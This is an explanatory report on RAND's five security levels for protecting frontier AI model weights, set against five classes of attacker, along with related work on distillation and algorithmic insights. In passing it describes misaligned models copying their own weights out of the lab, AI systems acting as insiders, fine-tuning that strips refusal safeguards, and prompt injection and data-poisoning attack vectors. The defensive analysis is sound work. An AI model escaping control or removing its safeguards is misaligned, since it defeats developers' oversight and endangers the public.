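# RAND's security levels for AI model weights: how developers' safety worries became security standards

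## Model weights, company safety policies and how security agencies grade threats

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, May 2024) describes five levels of protection for the file that holds what an AI model has learned. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. AI companies wrote the levels into their safety policies, and legislators and officials later used them too. Worries that AI developers had mostly discussed among themselves came to be expressed in the vocabulary of security agencies.

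RAND is a non-profit research organisation in Santa Monica, California. It began just after the Second World War as a project for the US Army Air Forces. Its traditional clients have been the Air Force and the rest of the Department of Defense, but it has also long advised on civilian policy.

### Weights and copies

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the products and another number called a bias, and passes the result on. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases until the network predicts its training text well. The final values are the model weights, and RAND counts the biases among them.

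The weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, take up terabytes of storage. Jason Clinton, chief information security officer of the AI developer Anthropic, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the one file that holds the weights.

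Model weights cost far more to make than to use. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developer also has to gather the data and do the research. A thief avoids all of this but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network before training, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

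Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can therefore see what people ask, screen requests and answers with a second model trained to detect dangerous content, keep logs, fix known weaknesses, and close accounts. OpenAI said in 2023 that it offered outsiders its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights.

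Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own machines avoids the filters and logs, which sit on the developer's computers. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but developers teach refusal by adjusting the weights, so anyone who holds the weights can adjust them again to undo it. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a think-tank primer on company safety policies, cites work by Pranav Gade and colleagues on doing this cheaply to Llama 2-Chat, a model that Meta had released openly. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that fine-tuning could "almost certainly" remove such safeguards for less than 1 per cent of what the model had cost to train. Anthropic therefore said it would judge how dangerous a model was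 by its underlying knowledge and abilities, and give no credit for refusals.

A leak is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall a file the way it can withdraw a service. RAND counted at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of models that were among the leading ones of their time, and pointed to press reports about Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral. RAND left openly released models out of its study because guarding one copy of the weights achieves nothing once anyone may download them.

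### What developers feared

By the end of 2023 developers had put three different fears on paper.

One worry was that a criminal or terrorist group would steal the weights, strip the safeguards and use the model to do something the group could not otherwise do. The usual example was biological weapons. Clinton told VentureBeat that people often assumed Anthropic guarded its weights as valuable intellectual property, but that the company was much more concerned about the technology reaching malicious or irresponsible people.

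Some people doubted this fear from the start. A Stanford policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and others, quoted in VentureBeat, argued that open weights should be judged by how much risk they add to what closed models and older technologies already allow, and that evidence of such added risk "remains quite limited". William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to worry because the know-how and many weights were already public. The two sides disagreed less than it seems, because they had different models in mind. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said he was not worried about current models either. But he thought it plausible that within two years models would matter greatly to national security, and that companies were not on course to protect them by then.

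Developers also feared theft by a rival state. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, opens with the claim that future models could "upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation-states". It asks for protection far beyond what is normal for commercial technology, and for governments to work with AI companies much as they do with banks and other critical infrastructure. A state could find the weights useful even if it did not want a weapon recipe. In its September policy, Anthropic guessed that the weights of some later model would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development programme, because the model could itself do AI research. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that if careful developers guard their weights badly, thieves who run the models with few precautions may gain an advantage over them.

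The remaining fear was about the model itself. Training does not reliably produce the aims a developer intends, and a model that pursues other aims is called misaligned. A capable enough misaligned model might work against its developer from the inside, or copy its own weights to computers outside the developer's control. Such copying is called self-exfiltration, from the security term for moving data out of the systems meant to hold it. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave two examples of the danger in merely possessing a powerful model: a model that someone steals and uses to make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

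Theft for misuse and theft by a state both involve a human adversary with a budget, a staff and a reason to attack, but a model could escape without one. Anthropic wrote that systems of this kind could become a source of catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them". The fears can overlap, since a thief might steal a model that then spreads by itself, which Anthropic listed as a small risk. But in 2023 it thought the next tier of models was unlikely to overcome even simple measures against stealing their own weights, so the security it promised for that tier was aimed mostly at human thieves. This was reasonable on the evidence of 2023, and it meant that escape got the least attention when companies began to specify security.

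### If a model can do X, then safeguard Y

In September 2023 nobody could show that dangerous models existed or rule out that they would exist soon. The policies that companies wrote, generally called safety frameworks, deal with this uncertainty by making a conditional promise. In the general form given in the Carnegie Endowment primer, if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. A capability threshold is the point at which a model's abilities call for the stronger safeguards.

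The primer gives the example of a model that could advise a person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. With the model's advice, this person would have a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

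Part of the appeal is that people can sign up to such a promise without agreeing about the future. Those who expect the capability next year can expect the safeguards then too, and those who think it will never arrive have agreed to little more than some testing. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind some months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds and eleven contained measures to protect the weights. METR also notes that safeguards on a deployed model work only as long as the developer alone has the weights, which is why protecting them matters to everything else in these frameworks.

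The promise means nothing unless someone can tell whether the "if" has come true and whether the "then" is in place. Even the "if" has proved hard to judge. Anthropic (2026) reported, after two and a half years with its policy, that thresholds set in advance were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high.

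A developer can test its safeguards against misuse by hiring skilled people to try to get dangerous answers out of the model. Security for the weights is harder to assess. Strong security depends on many separate practices, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, and a failure in one can undo the rest. A hired team's failure to break in is also weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail, because the service has tools the team lacks.

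The early policies avoided this problem by naming the attacker. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that non-state attackers would be "unlikely" to be able to steal the weights of its next tier of models and that states could not do so "without significant expense". Outsiders cannot check such a promise, and two companies could both make it in good faith but build very different defences. RAND observed that company frameworks often sorted models by the attackers they should withstand, but had not yet set out concrete plans for the security measures. It saw this as a public problem because the private judgement of one company's security team could have consequences far beyond the company. Elsewhere, RAND wrote of the need for a "shared language between AI developers and policymakers".

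### How security agencies reason

Defence and intelligence agencies had a language for grading threats. In outline, they name an adversary, estimate what it can do, choose security measures to match, and have someone with authority accept the result.

Security agencies begin with the adversary because no system is secure against everyone. A server that stores model weights might face an opportunist who scans the internet for outdated software, a criminal gang looking for something to ransom, or an intelligence service that wants these weights in particular and will wait two years to get them. A buyer or a minister who is told that the server is "secure" needs to know which of these attackers it should withstand.

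Analysts next estimate the adversary's means, including money, skill, staff, time and existing access. The price of an attack can be misleading. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a way to run code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That may be a real obstacle for a criminal, but a state that developed the tool for an earlier operation can reuse it at much lower cost.

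A control is a measure against an adversary, such as a piece of technology, a rule about people or a lock on a door. Anthropic, for example, lists limits on outbound bandwidth among its protections against non-state attackers. Model weights are so large that limiting bandwidth makes them slow to steal. Agencies usually pick controls from a control catalogue, a long reference list that describes each one in standard terms. The US government's catalogue, NIST SP 800-53 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups controls into families such as access control, personnel security and incident response. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or use.

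The last step is accreditation. An assessor checks whether the chosen controls are present and working, and a senior official reads the findings and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In US federal agencies, an official who accepts the risk signs an authorisation to operate, which covers a particular system in a particular setting, and is accountable for that decision. AI companies in 2023 had no equivalent, and decided for themselves which adversary to defend against, which controls to use and what standard of proof to meet.

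Civilian practice had moved somewhat away from fixed grades. RAND notes that general frameworks for digital security had come to let each organisation set its own requirements. This suits a firm that will bear the consequences of its own mistakes, but works less well for a frontier developer if a theft would mostly harm outsiders.

Security specialists divide their work into three aims. Confidentiality means that nobody sees or copies data without permission, integrity means that nobody alters it without permission, and availability means that authorised users can reach it when they need it. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, the only one of the three that RAND's levels address. Secretly retraining a model so that it misbehaves on cue breaches integrity, and knocking a developer's service offline breaches availability.

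The other idea is the insider threat, which is harm done by someone with authorised access. Outer defences do little against an employee who already has the password, whether the motive is a grudge, a bribe or blackmail. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many kinds of attack, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A standard defence is two-party control. In the version Anthropic recommended in 2023, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and an engineer who needs access must ask a colleague for it, give a reason and receive it only for a limited time.

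Insiders are defined by their authorised access, so an AI model that writes code on its developer's own systems can be one. By February 2026 Anthropic was planning to search its development records for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)".

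## How RAND made the report and why it chose weights as the thing to protect

RAND wanted to give AI developers a set of grades that tie protective measures to classes of attacker, like those security agencies already had. It released an interim report in 2023. RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (30 May 2024) announced the final version. Five of the final report's six authors worked at RAND: Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. The sixth, Dan Lahav, ran Pattern Labs, an AI security company later renamed Irregular. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had co-written the interim report.

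The report came out of RAND's Meselson Center, which Nevo directed. The centre studies biological threats as well as emerging technologies, so the fear that a thief might use a model to build a biological weapon was close to its usual work.

Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work, but the report does not name the donors. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October 2023. Neither notice links the money to this report.

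### Whom RAND consulted

RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to the report's method chapter. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and another six were prominent security experts from industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats. The conclusion puts the number of experts at 31, and RAND does not explain the difference.

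Eighteen of the 32 worked, or had worked, at a frontier developer. They knew how engineers store and use the weights, which few outsiders knew. Fourteen of them also worked for companies that would have to pay for any measures RAND proposed.

RAND thanks 18 experts by name. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, are well-known researchers on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intends. The list also includes the heads of information security at Anthropic (Jason Clinton), Google DeepMind (Vijay Bolina) and Google Cloud (Phil Venables). It includes two White House officials as well: Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, and Chris Inglis, a former National Cyber Director who had earlier been deputy director of the National Security Agency. RAND warns that not all of them support everything in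 the report. It separately thanks Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, among the people who helped with editing, reviewing and strategy.

The experts also helped to build the report. They estimated how feasible various attacks were, commented on RAND's draft estimates, and argued about them at workshops, although most of them commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND included an attack vector, one distinct way of getting closer to the weights, if it met any of three conditions:

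- RAND found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack.
- Most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work.
- Several experts said that real cases existed but that the evidence was not public.

The final report lists 38 attack vectors, down from the 40 that VentureBeat reported in the interim version. Outsiders cannot check the entries that rest on secret cases. But leaving them out would have skewed the list, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

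### What the report was for

RAND offered its levels as "a rough blueprint" for the concrete security plans that company safety frameworks still lacked. Each level pairs a class of attacker with a list of measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum needed to withstand it. A company's security team can compare its defences with the list to see what is missing. If a company says it plans to withstand criminal gangs, an official can look up what this would involve and ask about particular measures.

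RAND said the lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and expected them to need correcting. It also did not say which models need which level. It left others to judge how dangerous a model is and who might want it, and noted that assessing large-scale risks from models was still a young field.

RAND also wanted developers to start early. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, a 2024 article based on an interview with Nevo and Lahav, some of the necessary measures could take five years to put in place. They include hardware that decrypts the weights for use but keeps the decrypted copy inside. Nevo had thought it plausible that models would matter to national security within two years, so a developer that waited for a dangerous model before starting work could be years late.

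### The argument for weights

A frontier developer has many things worth stealing, including its model weights, architecture, training data, source code and staff know-how. RAND chose the weights because it thought losing them would do great harm and protecting them was feasible.

Stealing weights does harm partly because so much goes into making them. RAND estimates that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), and mentions a rumour that the training data came to more than 10 terabytes. The developer's improvements to its training methods also shape the weights. Anyone who wants an equivalent model without stealing it has to supply the computing power, data and methods.

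A stolen copy is also cheap to run. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief could run the model for about 15.6 trillion tokens before spending the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The thief might also study the model rather than use it. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, whose weights could help a criminal learn how to evade it.

RAND argues that weights are feasible to protect because the files are large and few people need to read them. If a developer limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes a million seconds, or 11.6 days, which gives security staff time to notice the unusual flow of data. Otherwise the owner may never learn of the theft, because copying does not alter the original. An idea for a better architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it or explain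 it in a conversation.

Most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that runs the model but does not let anyone copy the file. Many more people need to know the architecture, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model run faster. Developers do not fully control their training data, because they scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others.

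The size argument depends on the developer limiting how fast data can leave its network. Over an ordinary gigabit connection, which carries up to 125 megabytes a second, transferring the same terabyte takes a little over two hours. A thief who can run programs inside the network might also shrink the file first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would cut the 11.6 days to 2.9, though it would make the model somewhat worse. The experts disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some told RAND that the limits were incredibly useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work.

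They also disagreed about access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Commercial use makes the weights harder to isolate, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours and the machines that serve them need the weights. On balance, the feasibility argument holds up only for a developer that accepts limits on how its own staff work.

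### Know-how that fits in a conversation

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers what RAND's earlier report on model weights left out. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Some concern training, such as the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training or make a finished model run faster.

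A developer with these insights gets far more from its machines than one without them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Training runs meanwhile grew about fivefold a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched leading American models on several benchmarks in part because of better algorithms. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model, but this left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

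A stolen insight is harder to use than stolen weights, because the weights give a thief a working model, whereas a training recipe also requires computers, data and engineers. But an insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano and others published the core techniques in 2017. A spy who had obtained them earlier would not have had a model to run, but could have made any later language model much more useful. Weights are therefore more useful to a terrorist group with a few rented machines, while a state with its own AI industry might prefer the insight.

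Size does little to protect ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and drew on 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely. Participants said that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or casual talk at a party. RAND's measures for protecting weights are also much less effective for ideas. From its second security level up, RAND wants weights kept on servers and never on laptops, which rules out many attacks. Researchers cannot confine ideas in the same way, because they write them into code and documents, discuss them in messages, and remember them after leaving work.

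The 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the earlier list, and six are specific to insights:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the premises
- doing the same from inside
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The experts worried most about people. They rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, mainly because these attacks succeed through defenders' carelessness, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

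Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, which use the same five classes of attacker as the weight levels. The insight levels build on the weight levels, partly because someone who has a model's weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind it. The main addition is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that each person learns only what the job requires. At the second level, a research team informally keeps sensitive work to itself. The third level introduces formal compartments with code words and lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates the compartments by encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, all work on the protected insights happens at approved sites, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

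This would be a severe way to run a research company, where people often need to combine ideas from different teams. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered advanced physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals, essential for defending against states. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money. RAND does not say which insights a company should keep secret, and accepts that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second.

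RAND's choice to focus on weights still makes sense as a starting point, because weights are the easier asset to guard and a thief who gets them can use the model immediately. But a developer with very good weight security could still lose its lead through its employees' conversations.

### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can also reproduce much of a model's ability by asking it questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes how a large "teacher" model can pass on its abilities to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Distillation doesn't require a copy of the weights, so their size and the number of people with access to them don't matter.

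RAND had anticipated this in 2024. It defined its subject as the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and listed distillation next to model extraction, in which an attacker works backwards from a model's answers to its weights. The experts' views on how hard extraction is ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had already used ordinary API access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrix, which is a table that links tokens to the numbers the network uses for them.

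RAND's measures against such copying include a limit on how many requests a user can make with the same credentials. Events in 2026 suggest that such a limit is easy to get around. Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* recounts Anthropic's disclosure in February that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had conducted 16 million interactions with its model Claude, likely to train a competing model. That averages about 670 interactions per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer, so a developer would have to spot that the accounts were connected.

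Developers cannot treat all distillation as an attack. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the US Senate that Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics often use the technique in research. Theft law also does not fit distillation well. LawAI, a think tank, notes that a mass distiller gets the same kind of output that any legitimate user could get. It thinks the best argument for calling this trade secret theft is the unusual effort involved, such as coordinating many accounts to learn more than an ordinary customer could.

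Analysts disagree about how much distillation helps developers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives them lasting gains, just as models are starting to speed up AI research. An article in the security policy outlet War on the Rocks says that distillation explains less of recent Chinese performance than many in Washington believe. It attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards. Both claims could be true, since distillation could help a developer catch up even if most of its progress came from its own research.

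A distilled model learns only from the answers its trainer collects, so it may lack abilities that nobody asked about. Training it also takes computing power, so IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* asks the US government to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A thief with the weights, by contrast, has the whole model at once, including whatever the developer would have blocked at the API. Distillation therefore weakens RAND's claim that anyone without the weights must meet all the costs of training, but developers still have reason to guard the weights.

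RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) considers technical defences that make distillation much more expensive or the resulting model much worse. It concludes that such defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, and that governments might need broader policy tools.

### Weights that anyone can download

RAND left openly released models out of its study but took no general position on open release. It said only that a developer should first consider whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

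Supporters of open models question whether secrecy is the right aim. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told VentureBeat that security usually comes from letting anyone inspect a system, and that relying on obscurity is widely considered bad practice. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained about policymakers who "discuss AI weights like munitions rather than a medium".

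Heather Frase of Georgetown University saw a difference between open software and open weights. The people most at risk from a flaw in an open operating system are usually those who installed it, so they have a reason to find and fix it. But a model can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of a faked-video scam. Her point is a partial answer to Patry, because openness helps outsiders find faults in a model but does not stop a user who wants the model to do harm.

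Open models also make theft less valuable, because if a free model can already do nearly everything a guarded one can, a thief gains only the few remaining capabilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that techniques for improving a finished model are fairly cheap to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model it had downloaded, which can narrow the gap further.

The advantage of having the weights also shrinks over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a capability. As hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, more and more actors find it worthwhile to acquire the capability themselves. If the computing power needed to train GPT-4 kept halving every eight months and cost fell in step, its reported training cost of $78 million would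 drop to about $10 million after two years and $1.2 million after four, even without cheaper hardware. On those assumptions, guarding a dangerous model's weights would delay the spread of its abilities by a few years, and would help most while the model was new.

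## The five attacker categories and the five security levels

How hard it is to guard the weights during those few years depends on who wants to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), sorts attacks into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attack a system at that level should withstand.

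### Five classes of attack

Each category describes a single operation, not the group behind it. An intelligence service's routine operations belong in OC4, but an operation against a top-priority target, which may get far more of the service's resources, belongs in OC5. When an experienced hacker launches the same crude attack on thousands of companies, that operation belongs in OC1.

| Category | Comparable to | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
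|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
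| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

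Infrastructure means what an attacker already has when the operation begins, such as servers and hacking tools. The category names are only examples, and the definitions take precedence over them. A criminal gang that matched 100 specialists working for a year under a state's protection would count as OC4.

The attackers' budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Although the step to OC4 is one of the smaller budget increases, it adds powers that a criminal gang cannot easily buy, such as the ability to tap a country's telephone and internet lines.

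According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Published figures make this plausible. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. The full budget for one OC5 operation is more than a quarter of that sum, though it would be spread over several years.

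### What each level promises

Nevo and colleagues define the levels in these terms:

- A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1).
- A system at SL2 can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2).
- A system at SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4).
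- A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations that the most capable institutions treat as their highest priority (OC5).

These definitions describe outcomes, but none guarantees complete protection. "Likely" allows for failure, and "most", used at SL2, SL4 and SL5, allows for some attacks to succeed. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, because it requires only a reasonable case that the defences would work. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

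RAND calls the list of minimum measures for each level that level's benchmark. To write the benchmarks, RAND had to work out how each category of attacker might reach the weights.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The 38 attack vectors fall into nine categories. The examples below come from RAND's collection of real cases, few of which involved AI companies.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
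|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | An attacker broke into Uber in 2022 by sending an employee deceptive messages |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged the digital tokens that let users into Microsoft's cloud |
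| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted memory stick with security plans in the street |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A user typed a request that made MathGPT, a maths application built on GPT-3, run harmful code |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | The CIA worked out what an Egyptian cipher machine was doing by placing microphones in the office below |
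| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Thieves posing as night cleaners put devices that record keystrokes on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Hackers reached the payment data of the American retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

In most cases an attacker needs only one open route to steal the weights. A company with excellent software security can still lose them if a researcher forgets a copy on a poorly protected server. Some routes are also much cheaper than people expect. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 with a hidden chip that gives remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

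Disconnecting a network from the internet protects it less than it seems to. Many classified government networks automatically test whether data can escape to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year.

Recruiting an employee is also less risky for a spy than many people assume. The spy can hide that they work for a foreign state by inventing an employer and a purpose that suit the target. RAND gives the example of an employee who believes AI is advancing too fast. A spy could tell this person that the stolen material will help slow it down.

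### How RAND scored the attacks

Nevo and colleagues estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each category of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation using each attack vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 per cent.

The imagined victim is an average technology company with only widely available protection, roughly what SL1 requires. If an attack defeats a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant chip, the experts had to assume the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if copying them would take further attacks. Running code on an employee's laptop that has no useful permissions does not count.

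The chance of success also depends on whether the attacker is willing to attack. A strong state could seize a data centre with soldiers without much difficulty, but military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5. RAND notes that such an attack would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation.

The scores are pooled expert judgements. Some experts gave numbers and others gave ranges or comments, so RAND looked for a rough centre of opinion instead of calculating an average. It overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker if such attackers had already carried it out. It also marked seven vectors as likely to change very quickly: all five AI-specific attacks, password guessing, and social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

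RAND used the scores to help decide which security level each protective measure belongs in. It put a measure in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack the measure counters. Since the imagined company has little more than SL1 protection, the scores do not give the chance of success against a company that has reached SL3 or SL4.

### Two attacks under the rule

Almost anyone can attack outdated software. Software makers issue fixes, called patches, for flaws they discover, but some customers do not install them. Free and commercial toolkits let people with very little skill test a system for many known flaws. Nevo and colleagues score this attack 3 for OC1, 4 for OC2 and OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5.

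The score for OC1 is already above 1, so under the rule the first defence belongs at SL1. At that level the company must update its devices within two weeks, or within a month if updating is especially difficult. At SL2 employees' devices must have security updates within seven days, and production systems, which run the company's live services, within 21. At SL3 critical updates are due within two days for employees' devices and seven for production systems. The rule doesn't explain why the deadlines get shorter, but it is probably because better attackers move faster. RAND mentions flaws in a widely used remote-access product that attackers exploited within days of a patch.

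A side-channel attack requires much more of the attacker, who must work out a secret from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its power use, sound or radio emissions. The attacker may need only the tiny key that decrypts the weights, so the attack could succeed even if, as many people in the field think, these traces carry too little data to leak terabytes of weights. Nevo and colleagues give side-channel attacks a score of 1 for OC1 through OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5.

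OC4 is the first category to score above 1, so the first defences appear at SL4. Machines that hold weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall next to an untrusted space. SL5 adds more advanced measures, such as deliberate noise and time delays that disguise what the machine is doing.

The low scores for OC1 to OC3 are questionable. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room using equipment that cost $3,000, well within OC2's budget. Presumably the experts thought that most criminals would lack the skill or would not get close enough. If the skill spreads, defences against this attack would be needed at SL3 or lower.

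RAND counts eight vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although the scores show nine. Eight of them, including side-channel attacks, armed break-ins and training a spy to apply for a job at the company, first score above 1 at OC4. The ninth, military takeover, scores above 1 only at OC5.

The rule was also only a starting point. Leaving infected memory sticks around an office scores 2 even for amateurs, which points to SL1. But training about untrusted devices starts at SL2, and the company disables USB ports for unapproved devices only at SL3. RAND also considered how measures work together, whether there was a backup if one failed, and what the experts thought of each draft.

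### What each level adds

Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions and the outside standards that RAND draws on.

| Level | Main additions | Outside standards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Encrypted weights; a record of who accessed them; a second proof of identity at login; ordinary commercial security products | The first stage of a US government model for "zero trust" networks |
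| SL2 | Weights only on servers; hardware keys for login; guarded data centres; testing by outside hackers; security staff on call day and night | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed copies; interfaces that make copying hard; approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence | NIST SP 800-171, and later the US Defense Department's CMMC 2.0 Level 3 |
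| SL4 | Weights on physically separate systems; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption while the weights are in use; vetting of investors; four independent layers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; personal protection for key staff; eight independent layers | Protection equal to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information |

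A zero trust network checks every request, even one from inside the company. The US government's model for such networks has four stages, and RAND matches them to SL1 through SL4.

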